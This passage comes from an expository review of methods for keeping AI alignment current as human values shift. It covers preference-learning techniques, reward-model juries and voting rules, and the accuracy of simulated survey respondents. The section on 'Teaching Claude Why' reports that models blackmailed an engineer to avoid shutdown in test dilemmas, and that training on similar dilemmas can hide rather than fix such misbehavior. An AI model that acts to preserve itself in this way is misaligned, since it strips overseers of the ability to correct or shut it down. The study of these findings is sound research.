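The first test used invented preferences defined by eight weights, with 20 comparisons at each of 100 steps. The weights stayed fixed for 33 steps, changed gradually over the next 33 and then stayed fixed again. Discounting and sliding windows both predicted the final preferences much better than ordinary DPO. Discounting took fewer rounds of training than the sliding window, even when the window had its ideal length of 33 steps. The final accuracy of discounting was about the same for any discount factor γ between 0.5 and 0.9.

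The other tests used a version of Llama 2, a small language model from 2023. In one test, opinions on global issues shifted gradually over 100 steps from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. The discounted model picked the currently preferred answer more than 60 percent of the time, compared with about 55 percent for ordinary DPO. Adding the date of each comparison to the prompt made little difference. In another test, one automatic reward model labeled the early comparisons and a second, which scored answers differently, labeled the later ones. Discounting helped most, by up to 20 percentage points, when the switch came late and reversed most of the labels. The two methods did about equally well when the switch reversed 70 percent of the labels or fewer, or when there was no switch.

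These are early results, and the tests were favorable to the method. No real person changed their mind in any of them. For one dataset, the researchers calculated γ from the date of the switch, which a developer wouldn't know. An accuracy just above 60 percent is modest when guessing would give 50.

Discounting also commits a developer to one answer about whose preferences count, as Son and colleagues point out using the categories of Carroll and colleagues. The designers favor present preferences over past ones, and once they release the model, its users get a model that reflects preferences from before the release. And if this year's survey happened to reach mostly young people, discounting would give that skewed sample extra weight.

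### Forgetting only what has changed

The hospital's respondents changed their minds about children but not about years of life. Discounting weakens the old evidence on both, so the hospital would have to relearn what it already knew about years of life. *PEARL* is meant to avoid this. It is a small program that chooses among answers from several language models and then receives the user's rating of the one it chose. Like similar programs, it measures how much evidence it has about each combination of features, and tries out options when it has little evidence about them. In the standard version, the measured certainty can only grow, so after a user's tastes change, the program keeps making the same mistake with high certainty. *PEARL* lowers the certainty when a prediction is further off than usual for that user, and only for the features of the answer whose rating it mispredicted.

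The program tracks what is usual with a running average:

New average error = 0.3 × old average error + 0.7 × latest error

If a user's average error has been 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the next error is 0.50, the average jumps to 0.38, and the program experiments more with that user. The researchers present this response to a single error as an advantage. But people often reverse their answers even when their values haven't changed, so one large error is weak evidence that they have. A false alarm does limited harm, though, because the average falls again as soon as the predictions improve.

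In tests with ratings from 1,500 real people, *PEARL* scored 3 to 10 points out of 100 higher than discounting and sliding windows. A program that never updated did worse than choosing answers at random. However, the tests simulated changing preferences by reversing some users' ratings, so that their favorite answers became their least favorite. This is a strange way to test a method meant for partial change, since someone who reverses every rating has changed their mind about nearly everything.

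Any system that learns from reactions to its own choices seems to need some experimentation. In *PREFER*, the version that selected material partly at random recovered better after the simulated change than one that didn't, probably because it kept gathering evidence about things the user hadn't liked before. A hospital can't give a kidney to the less suitable patient to see how people react, but it can experiment with its survey questions.

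Developers can also keep retraining the language model itself. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) tests a method that learns only from how users reply. The updated model beat its starting version more than 85 percent of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95 percent of the time after 200. Earlier preferences remained strong as the model learned new ones. But another language model both simulated the users and judged the results, so the updated model may partly have learned to produce responses that the judging model rates highly. In their survey of the field, *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn that continual updates can gradually overwrite behavior established by earlier training. Most of the remedies they review protect a model's abilities in general, but its safety-related behavior needs protection most.

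### A jury of personal reward models

Like ordinary training, the methods described so far merge people's disagreements into a single set of scores. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) instead keeps people separate and updates the system by changing who is represented. Freedman worries that developers will put off updates if each one means starting over, and that widely used AI would then hold society to old values. As an illustration, the paper imagines that researchers had built a widely used AI in 1956 and fixed their own values in it.

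The first step is to learn a small number of reward components that people share. Each component scores an answer on one dimension, and each person's reward model adds up the components using that person's own weights. The hospital's formula has this form, with years of life and number of children as its components. For a chatbot, a neural network has to learn the components and everyone's weights together from a large set of comparisons, each labeled with the person who made it. Developers do this resource-intensive step only once.

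In the second step, the language model writes several candidate answers to a question. A jury of personal reward models ranks them, a voting rule combines the rankings, and the system gives the winning answer. The developers can look up how each juror voted, which they can't do with a reward model trained on pooled answers.

The third step is to recruit new people when values may have shifted. They answer a small selection of the original questions. The developers keep the components fixed and fit only each person's weights, an ordinary logistic regression with few unknowns. Freedman cites earlier research in which ten comparisons per person were enough. The resulting reward models join the pool from which the developers draw juries. The method responds to changes that have already happened rather than predicting future values.

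### A test with jurors from three centuries

Nobody has data from future people, so Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the past. The components were six moral concerns from a psychological questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman chose typical weights for each century by hand and drew individual jurors from around them. For example, three-quarters of the 16th-century jurors had weights of about 1.2 for authority, 1.2 for purity and −1.0 for equality, while 70 percent of the 21st-century jurors had weights of about −0.4, −0.6 and 1.2 for the same concerns. The 20th-century jurors were half traditionalists and half liberals.

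A language model wrote candidate answers to each question, and each answer got a rating from −2 to 2 on every concern. The simulated jurors compared answers to six practice questions on topics such as blasphemy and divorce, and Freedman fitted the jurors' weights to these choices. For three new questions, on gender equality, marriage and witchcraft, the fitted models ranked 86 to 91 percent of answer pairs in the same order as the jurors' true weights did.

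Juries of 30 voted on the new questions, and Freedman repeated each vote with 200 different juries. On most questions, the winning answer differed across the three centuries.

That result follows almost directly from the weights Freedman chose, so it shows that the parts of the method work together but little about how values have actually changed. The 86 to 91 percent is more informative, because it shows that a small number of choices can reveal a person's weights. But the test supplied the method with the correct components, and its jurors chose exactly as the statistical model assumes. With real people, the method would have to discover the components, and the answers would be affected by fatigue, misunderstandings and opinions formed on the spot. Researchers have checked the six concerns across modern populations but not across time, a limitation Freedman acknowledges.

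### How the voting rule decides

Freedman compared four voting rules. Plurality counts only first choices. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly removes the answer with the fewest first choices and transfers those votes to each juror's next choice. The Borda count gives points for every place in a ranking. Copeland's method picks the answer that wins the most head-to-head majority contests.

When all the jurors came from one century, the four voting rules usually agreed. When the jury mixed all three centuries, they agreed on only one of the three questions. On gender equality and marriage, plurality and instant-runoff most often elected the 16th-century jury's favorite, while Borda and Copeland most often elected the 20th-century jury's favorite.

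An invented vote by 30 jurors shows how this can happen.

| Jurors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Traditional | Moderate | Progressive |
| 4 | Moderate | Traditional | Progressive |
| 3 | Moderate | Progressive | Traditional |
| 10 | Progressive | Moderate | Traditional |

The traditional answer wins under plurality with 13 first choices. Instant-runoff removes the moderate answer, which has only seven, and the traditional answer then beats the progressive one by 17 to 13. But the moderate answer would beat the traditional one by 17 to 13 and the progressive one by 20 to 10, so it wins under Copeland's method. It also wins the Borda count, with two points for a first choice and one for a second, scoring 37 to the traditional answer's 30 and the progressive one's 23. Rules that depend on first choices favor a united bloc over a compromise that is few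 people's favorite.

For a jury that changes over time, this means older jurors who agree with each other can outweigh newer ones who don't. Freedman prefers instant-runoff because adding a near-copy of an answer doesn't affect the result, and language models tend to write several similar answers. Under plurality, the copies would split the vote. According to earlier work that Freedman cites, ordinary training, in which one reward model learns from everybody's pooled choices, amounts to a Borda count. A developer who replaced it with a jury and instant-runoff could therefore get different answers even if nobody's values had changed.

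The jury can only choose among the candidate answers it receives. If the language model writes ten answers that all reflect old-fashioned values, new jurors won't help much. Freedman asked the language model for answers that varied on the six concerns. This avoids the problem only for disagreements somebody has already thought of.

### How far behind can the jury fall?

Suppose the developers recruit new jurors at regular intervals and dismiss them after a while. The jury then always consists of people recruited in the last w steps. A long window gives a large jury but keeps people whose views may be out of date. Freedman proves a limit on the resulting error, meaning the distance between the jury's values and the current population's:

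Error ≤ estimation error + sampling error + (w − 1)d / 2

To measure distance, Freedman represents each person's weights as an arrow of length 1, because a juror's ranking depends only on the weights' relative sizes. The distance between two groups is the average distance the arrows would have to move to turn one group into the other. The drift d is the most the population can move in one step.

Estimation error arises because the developers fit each juror's weights to a limited number of choices. Sampling error arises because a jury is a small sample of the population. The last term is staleness. The newest jurors are up to date, those from one step earlier are at most d behind, those from two steps earlier at most 2d, and so on up to (w − 1)d. The average of these bounds is (w − 1)d / 2.

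Suppose the developers recruit 100 jurors per step, the population drifts by 0.02 per step, estimation error is zero, and sampling error is 1 divided by the square root of the number of jurors.

| Window (w) | Jurors | Sampling error | Staleness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 100 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 3 steps | 300 | 0.058 | 0.020 | 0.078 |
| 10 steps | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.090 | 0.122 |

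A window of three steps is best here. Keeping jurors from the last ten steps is worse than keeping only the newest step's jurors, even though it makes the jury ten times as large. If values drifted a tenth as fast, the best window would be about 14 steps.

The square-root rule is optimistic because when people differ on several dimensions at once, a sample needs to be much larger to cover all the combinations. Freedman estimates that with six components, sampling error falls only with roughly the fifth root of the number of jurors. With that rate, the best window in the same example moves to six steps and the total error rises to 0.33. A developer therefore shouldn't copy a window length from an example like this one. The result also depends on d, which nobody knows in advance. It has to be as large as the biggest jump in any single step. After a sudden shift in opinion, it would be better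 to dismiss the old jurors at once.

The developers recruit new people every time, so this approach works whether individuals change their minds or the population's membership changes. As with any series of fresh samples, though, the results can't show which has happened.

### Values outside the fixed components

The jury can represent only differences that the original components capture. Suppose the hospital built its components from years of life and number of children, and people later come to care about how long a patient has waited. Two patients are alike except that one has waited five years longer. If people now give each year of waiting a weight of 0.20, the patient who has waited longer scores 1.0 higher, and people will choose that patient about 73 percent of the time. Every juror's reward model still gives the two patients the same score and predicts 50 percent. Recruiting more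 jurors won't change this, because no combination of weights on the two original components can give the patients different scores.

The new jurors' choices can also make it look as if people care more about children, if the patients with children in the survey questions happen to have waited longer. The jury would then favor parents who have only just joined the waiting list.

Freedman's limit on the error does not detect this. It measures the distance between the jury and the population only in terms of the fixed components, so the calculated error could be zero even if the jury doesn't reflect what people now care about most. New jurors also answer a selection of the original questions, which may not cover the new concern. A hospital could check for this problem by adding some new questions and testing how well the fitted models predict the answers. If predictions get worse but people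 answer repeated questions as consistently as before, a component is probably missing, and the hospital has to repeat the expensive first step.

### Switching between ready-made policies

A household robot could adapt to its owner even faster if it had already learned a suitable way of behaving. *Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) proposes training many policies in advance, each best for a different set of priorities. The robot starts with a default policy, observes how the owner reacts, and switches to another if the reaction suggests that the priorities are wrong.

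Suppose a cleaning robot has three policies that differ in how well they clean and how little they disturb people.

| Policy | Cleaning | Quiet | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 10 | 2 | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| Balanced | 7 | 6 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Discreet | 3 | 9 | 4.8 | 6.0 |

The robot begins with weights of 0.7 for cleaning and 0.3 for quiet, so it uses the thorough policy. If the user winces at the noise, the robot raises the weight on quiet to 0.5 and switches to the balanced policy. The switch takes a few multiplications and no training. Harland and colleagues also describe a more gradual version, in which the robot moves only to a neighboring policy each time. Users may find that less erratic, but the robot takes longer to respond to a big change.

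The hard part is interpreting the reaction. The user may have winced because of a headache, or because the robot broke a vase. Harland and colleagues suggest considering what the robot just did, how users usually feel about it, and this user's history. They have not tested this framework, so we don't know how often a robot would read people correctly. Like the jury, the method is limited to what its designers prepared. If the user cares about privacy and none of the policies was trained with privacy in mind, the robot has nothing suitable to switch to.

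Harland and colleagues also stress that such a system learns of a mistake only after somebody reacts to it. They suggest that it should explain its changes and make up for harm as well as correct its behavior. This may be good enough for small annoyances at home. It would be a bad way to allocate kidneys, since the harm can't be undone and a family whose relative didn't get one will be upset however fair the decision was.

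### Retraining on a revised statement of values

Some developers describe in writing how their models should behave, as Anthropic does in its constitution for the chatbot Claude. In principle, they can update a model simply by consulting people, revising the text and training the model on the new version. But no text or set of examples covers every situation, so the training has to carry over to situations it didn't include.

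*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied when this happens. Anthropic had found that Claude and other models sometimes seriously misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained older Claude models on different kinds of material and measured how often they misbehaved in three such tests. The amounts are in tokens.

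| Training material | Amount | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the model explaining its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Showing the model the right action in situations nearly the same as the tests helped surprisingly little, but adding the reasons helped a lot. Training on advice for users facing a choice worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas with about 1/28 of the material, even though the AI had to make the choice in the tests. The advice also led to the best overall result in a broader assessment of misbehavior. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehavior in separate audits, so it mostly made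 the tests less useful as a warning.

The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution more closely. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI systems behave well. A large set of these reduced the blackmail rate in one test from 65 to 19 percent, though the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. The models still didn't treat the values entirely as their own, since they answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

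None of these experiments replaced an old set of values with a new one. The closest evidence comes from Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), who trained models on documents about a written specification before the usual training on examples. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values if their documents described different specifications. This suggests that developers could revise the specification and keep their examples. But the documents came first, so developers who followed the same order would have to repeat the training on examples after every revision. It is also unclear whether a finished model's values can be replaced as easily as an unfinished model's values can be set. The lasting effect that Kutasov and colleagues found, though welcome when the values are right, might be an obstacle when they need to change.

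More recent experience at Anthropic is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, because Kutasov and colleagues looked for the training that generalized best and measured it on a limited set of tests. But Lindsey's account is seven months newer and covers more than one series of experiments, so developers shouldn't assume that a revised document will change a model's behavior in every context.

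They also need ways to check whether an update worked. Lindsey reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to tell from a model's output why it acted as it did. If the hospital retrained a chatbot on a new policy about dependent children, it should test the chatbot on cases left out of the training. It could ask about livers instead of kidneys, or have the chatbot draft a letter to a family instead of answering a policy question.

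Some AI systems will do work too complex for anyone to evaluate as a whole. In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues suggest training a model to break such work into parts that people can still judge, so that their current values can keep guiding the model. This depends on good parts adding up to a good whole, which the researchers say still needs to be measured. That assumption can fail in organ allocation, where each decision may look reasonable even though one region loses nearly all the close decisions.

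## How well do simulated respondents match real people at one moment?

Most methods for updating a model need new answers from people, which are slow and expensive to collect. A hospital could instead ask a language model to answer as its stakeholders would. If these simulated respondents can't match people's answers at one point in time, the hospital has little reason to rely on them to track change.

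### Making a simulated respondent

Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced the method as "silicon sampling" in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They gave GPT-3, an early language model, short descriptions of participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a large political survey, and had it answer as those people would. The simulated answers had much the same pattern as the real ones. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), Ku, Liu and colleagues point out that Argyle's team compared whole groups of answers and did not measure how accurately the model predicted each person's answers.

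The simplest description is a list of demographic facts. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025), one prompt describes a 43-year-old Black man who is slightly liberal, doesn't attend church and dislikes discussing politics with his family. The question that follows is whether he would want the government to spend more, less or the same on helping people pay for health insurance. The researchers invented this man by drawing each of his characteristics at random from the survey's totals.

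A digital twin needs much more information, all of it about one real person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. They put each person's transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a prompt and told a language model to imitate that person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, used survey answers from a public dataset called Twin-2K-500. Each prompt contained one person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, thinking skills, economic preferences and other topics.

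The model then either picks one answer or gives a probability for each option. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tried both in *When Synthetic Users Fail* and found that probabilities reproduced a population's answers much better. One likely reason is that a model asked for a single answer tends to pick the most probable one every time. If 60 percent of a group favors patient A, the model may choose A for everyone, making the simulated group look unanimous.

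### Right averages, wrong people

Suppose four stakeholders rate, from 0 to 10, how much a patient's children should count, and then how much waiting time should count. The table compares their ratings with those from three simulations.

| Stakeholder | Real ratings | Simulation X | Simulation Y | Simulation Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 and 2 | 5 and 5 | 8 and 8 | 2 and 8 |
| Ben | 8 and 2 | 5 and 5 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 8 |
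| Carla | 2 and 8 | 5 and 5 | 8 and 8 | 8 and 2 |
| David | 2 and 8 | 5 and 5 | 2 and 2 | 8 and 2 |

Every simulation has the correct average of 5 on both questions. But in X everyone answers 5, although the real group is split. Y has the right number of 8s and 2s on each question, but its respondents care about both things or neither, unlike anyone in the real group. Z exactly matches the answers of the group as a whole, but gives each person the opposite of their own views.

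Average error, a common measure of accuracy, doesn't show these differences well. X misses each rating by 3 points, Y also misses by 3 on average, and Z misses by 6. So X scores as well as Y and better than Z, although it contains no information about anyone.

How closely a simulation must match real people depends on its use. A hospital that wants the average weight people give to children needs only correct averages. A jury of personal reward models also needs realistic combinations of views, because each juror's ranking depends on all of that juror's weights together. A digital twin that speaks for an unconscious patient has to match that particular patient. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reviewed 52 studies that used simulated respondents. Thirty-five checked only averages, 11 checked the distribution of answers, and six compared predictions with each person's answers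 to several questions.

### Averages

Language models predict fairly well which opinions are popular. When Ahn and colleagues reanalyzed 133 questions from the study by Peng and colleagues, the digital twins' average answer to each question correlated at 0.77 with the average answer from real people.

Across the 164 outcomes that Peng and colleagues measured, the twins' average differed from the real average by 0.35 standard deviations, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of them. The researchers calculated that an average from ten randomly chosen people would be off by about as much. A hospital that wanted only an average could therefore do about as well by asking ten stakeholders. Creating more twins wouldn't help, because they would mostly share the same error.

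### Variety and combinations

Simulated respondents usually disagree with each other less than real people do. In three of the four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was typically between 49 and 63 percent of the real one. Asking the model for the probability of each answer avoids some of this problem. Chen and colleagues used that method and came close to the real distribution of answers on ten questions about American social attitudes. But separate probabilities for each question don't show which answers go together in one person.

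Kumagae and Kaneko tested this directly in October 2026. For *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026), they used the American part of the World Values Survey and the 2024 ANES, and picked 100 questions from each. Six language models answered as people with given demographic characteristics. The researchers treated each respondent's 100 answers as one point and calculated the distance between any two respondents as their average difference per question. They then looked for the simulated respondent closest to each real person:

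Coverage gap = distance from real people to the nearest simulated respondent / distance from real people to the nearest other real person

Both distances are 95th percentiles, so the measure depends mainly on the people who are hardest to match. If the distance is 0.36 to the nearest simulated respondent and 0.30 to the nearest real one, the coverage gap is 0.36/0.30, or 1.2. A new sample of real people would have a gap of about 1.

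| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model that keeps the correlations between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Random draws, one question at a time | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |

The random draws gave each answer as often as real people did but did not reproduce any connections between questions, so a respondent's view of religion, for example, was unrelated to their view of abortion. Every language model still did worse than these draws in the main test. Some models produced respondents who clustered around typical profiles. On the ANES, others produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real person.

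The statistical methods had an advantage in this comparison, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people the methods were meant to match. A hospital without survey data couldn't use them. The language models improved when they were given all of a respondent's earlier answers, and some of the stronger models did slightly better than random draws. None did better than the statistical model that kept the correlations. Even with 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 real people, the three language models tested at that size still had coverage gaps between 1.09 and 1.13 on the World Values Survey, while the random draws reached 1.00.

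### Particular people

Park and colleagues tested their digital twins on the General Social Survey. Because people don't always repeat their own answers, the participants took the survey again two weeks later. In the original study's best-known result, the twins matched people's answers 85 percent as accurately as the people matched their own, according to *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, an announcement by Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

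In 2026 the researchers revised the study to use a newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5, and to include more comparisons. The last column below shows each accuracy divided by the participants' own accuracy.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers | Share of people's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 75% |
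| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75 percent, so a twin's score of 85 percent is less impressive than it sounds. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency the twin closes. Twins built from interviews closed half of the gap, and those built from interviews and surveys closed two-thirds, which is real progress in predicting individuals. Demographic facts added only about one percentage point, even with a recent language model.

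Accuracy also depended on the type of question. Participants played games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with someone else. Interviews and surveys didn't improve the predictions of these choices, and none of the twins did better than predicting that everyone would make the average choice. The hospital could have the same problem, since people can describe their values in an interview and still choose differently when they have to give something up.

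In July 2026, Chen and colleagues reported tests of four language models that simulated people based only on demographics. The tests used the ten questions about American attitudes and 16 questions about values covering 63 countries. They compared each model with a lookup table, which predicted the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. On the American questions, the best models matched the table's accuracy of about 59 percent, and a simple statistical model reached 62 percent. On the international questions, the table's accuracy was about 39 percent and the language models' only 17 to 28 percent. The models were not the newest, but the larger ones also did worse than the table.

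More relevant information helps, as Ku and colleagues found with a political survey from Taiwan. They gave language models a person's answers to 28 questions and had them predict 14 others. The best model was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for always guessing the most common answer. A conventional statistical model trained on about 960 other respondents was right 58 percent of the time.

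### Why one study found 85 percent and another 0.20

Peng and colleagues invited the people whose answers make up the Twin-2K-500 dataset to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 did. These participants and their digital twins answered the same questions, on topics such as hiring algorithms, privacy and whether they would share a news article. In the table, accuracy is 100 percent minus the average error as a percentage of the answer scale.

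| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| Demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Full survey history | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Simulating each person from more than 500 of their answers was barely more accurate than using 14 demographic facts. The correlation rose more but remained low. The researchers tried several other language models and settings, and the best combination reached a correlation of 0.23.

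Much of the contrast with the 85 percent comes from how the two studies scored the answers. Suppose people give waiting time an average rating of 8 and hair color an average rating of 1. If every twin answers 8 and 1, the twins' answers will be close to most people's and will rise and fall with them from one question to the next. But they won't show who rates waiting time at 9 and who rates it at 7. The correlation of 0.20 measures only how well the twins capture such differences between people, because it compares people on one question at a time.

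Ahn and colleagues checked how much this matters by scoring a simple prediction, the average of other people's answers to each question. On the original test of the Twin-2K-500 twins, which had seemed to show high accuracy, the twins reached 89.0 percent of people's own retest accuracy, while the average reached 92.6 percent. The average also beat the simulated respondents in the other three datasets, by 1.1 to 1.9 points out of 100.

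The studies also differed in what they asked. The interviews by Park and colleagues covered politics, family and religion, which are also major topics in the General Social Survey. They removed questions that overlapped too closely, but the interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about many things that the survey histories didn't cover. Twins seem to do best when the new question resembles something the person has already discussed.

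People's inconsistent answers limit how well any model can predict them, but they explain less of the simulated twins' failure than the stable differences the twins missed. The Twin-2K-500 participants answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues found that 61 percent of the variation around each question's average was stable, but the twins' predictions accounted for only about 5 percent. Most of the stable variation was in how people answered particular questions, rather than in a general habit of giving high or low ratings. The hospital's weights depend on the same kind of difference, since they reflect how much someone cares about children compared with waiting time.

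The survey histories contained more information than the language model used. A conventional statistical model, trained on the same records and on other people's answers to the target questions, accounted for about 15 percent of the variation. So a hospital that already has some real answers to its question may learn more by analyzing them statistically than by building twins.

### Repeating a simulation with real people

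Researchers often use simulated users to test methods for learning preferences, including several of the methods for updating models. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) checked whether such a test would give the same result with people.

In the task, GPT-4o summarized an article and a user edited the summary to suit an audience, such as children watching television. One algorithm showed GPT-4o the user's five latest edits before it wrote the next summary. Another kept a running list of the user's apparent preferences. A third version did not learn from the edits. The researchers measured how closely each new summary resembled the user's edited version. When GPT-4o also simulated the user, both learning algorithms did better than the non-learning version after a single edit, and then stopped improving.

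The researchers then gave real people ten summaries each and analyzed the results from 30 participants. The algorithm that used past edits produced no significant improvement. The one that kept a list did produce an improvement, but all eight people in that group seemed to have simply cut sentences, so it may reflect low effort. Gröner and Chiou concluded that neither algorithm was worth using, the opposite of what the simulation suggested.

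As a simulated user, GPT-4o was unusually easy to learn from. Its edits were more consistent and more extreme than people's, and it rewrote text where people often just deleted some. Its versions for children averaged 157 tokens, while people's averaged 88. GPT-4o was also the model learning from these edits, so it was learning from its own style of writing.

The human experiment gives a reason to doubt that high scores with simulated users, such as those reported for learning from user interactions, will carry over to people. It can't show that the algorithms are useless, because the groups had only 8 to 13 people and the researchers had excluded 34 of the 64 who finished, either for working too fast or for leaving the first summary unchanged.

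### Causes of the errors

One proposed cause is that simulated respondents stay too close to the language model's default answers. Peng and colleagues found that simulated twins given a person's full survey history were closer to the same model with no personal information than to that person. This reduces the variety of answers, which can make an experiment's effects look larger because researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation. A half-point difference is an effect of 0.25 if the standard deviation is 2, but 0.5 if it is 1. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues repeated, simulations based on demographics typically overstated effects by a factor of 8.2. Adding interviews and surveys reduced this factor to 4.9.

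Restoring the variety in simulated answers doesn't necessarily make the predictions for each person more accurate. After Peng and colleagues trained a language model further on people's survey answers, the spread of its answers rose from 63 to 93 percent of the spread among real people. But Ahn and colleagues examined its predictions and found that it captured less of what was distinctive about each person's answers than it had before the extra training.

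Language models also tend to be more knowledgeable and rational than the people they imitate. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026), one scenario tests whether people refuse a vaccine because they would rather do nothing than risk causing harm. About 45 percent of people typically refuse, but the refusal rates for five language models were between 0.2 and 9.4 percent. In kidney allocation, a twin with knowledge of the prognosis for skin cancer might favor a patient whom the real person would rank low.

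Models may also give the answer that sounds most acceptable. Developers train them not to express prejudice, which helps in ordinary use but is a problem when they have to represent people with prejudiced views. Chapala and colleagues simulated 5,441 respondents on ten ANES questions, and the simulated respondents gave too many socially desirable answers, such as support for more spending on health insurance. Asking what "this respondent" would think, instead of "you", reliably reduced the excess for two of the three models. Instructions to be sincere or analytical did not consistently help. However, the socially desirable answer was also the more left-wing one on every question where the researchers could identify it, so political bias could explain part of the result.

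Stereotyping is another problem. Chen and colleagues found that political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in confidence in banks among people in the American survey, but as much as 67 percent in the simulations. Zhang and Ma suggest this could happen when a model is told, for example, that someone is 65 and responds as if that person were also retired, in poor health or on a certain income.

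Too little variety within groups can produce the same distortion. Suppose three conservatives rate the importance of children at 3, 5 and 7, and three liberals rate it at 5, 7 and 9. Politics explains 27 percent of the variation. If a simulation gives every conservative a 5 and every liberal a 7, both group averages are right, but politics explains all of the variation. The models Chen and colleagues tested also exaggerated the differences between group averages. Someone who used them to find the demographic group with the strongest view on an issue would have picked the wrong group in 50 to 72 percent of cases.

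Richer information about each person reduces several of these errors but doesn't remove them. On most of the distortions that Park and colleagues measured, simulations based on both interviews and surveys were about half as far from real people as simulations based on demographics alone. Their choices in the money games, however, were no less rational.

### How much the analyst's choices matter

Anyone who simulates respondents has to choose a language model, a prompt, which personal details to include and a temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. Cummins (2025) tested 252 combinations of these choices in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*. He used each combination to simulate the same 85 people, who had answered questions about whether the world is just and about their feelings toward Black and white Americans.

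The correlation between the two attitudes was 0.26 among the real people and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across the simulations. The most accurate combination of settings gave 0.24, but raising its temperature from 1 to 1.5 changed the result to −0.18. Settings that worked well for one purpose often failed for another. For example, those that ranked people more accurately on belief in a just world tended to estimate the correlation less accurately.

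Because the sample had only 85 people, the real correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.45. When Cummins repeatedly split the real sample in half, the halves typically differed by 0.24, about as much as the simulations differed from real data, so the average simulation was no worse than a very small survey. But a researcher could choose settings that supported almost any conclusion. Cummins also repeated part of the original study by Argyle and colleagues with 66 combinations of settings. The correlation between the relationships among simulated answers and those among real answers ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, depending on the combination.

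A hospital could guard against this by fixing its settings in advance and testing them on real answers it hadn't used to choose them. Even a good result would apply only to similar questions. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that a match in one setting can't guarantee that a simulation is free of systematic error in another. Twins that predict how people weigh years of life may still be wrong about how people weigh dependent children. To find out, the hospital has to ask some real people about children too, and can then use their answers to correct the simulation statistically.

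## Do simulated respondents change as real people do?

Suppose 40 percent of a hospital's stakeholders thought in 2006 that a patient's children should count, and 60 percent think so in 2026. If a language model's estimate is 57 percent for both years, it has good snapshot alignment, since it is only 3 points off in 2026. But it has no change alignment, because it misses the 20-point rise.

The two terms come from Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, who tested four language models for both.

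### Forty countries on a cultural map

The study used the World Values Survey, which covers religion, family, politics and other topics in many countries and is repeated in rounds called waves. Each wave samples new people, so the survey tracks populations and not individuals. The study covered four waves, from about 1999 to 2023, and the 40 countries that took part in the latest wave and at least two of the others.

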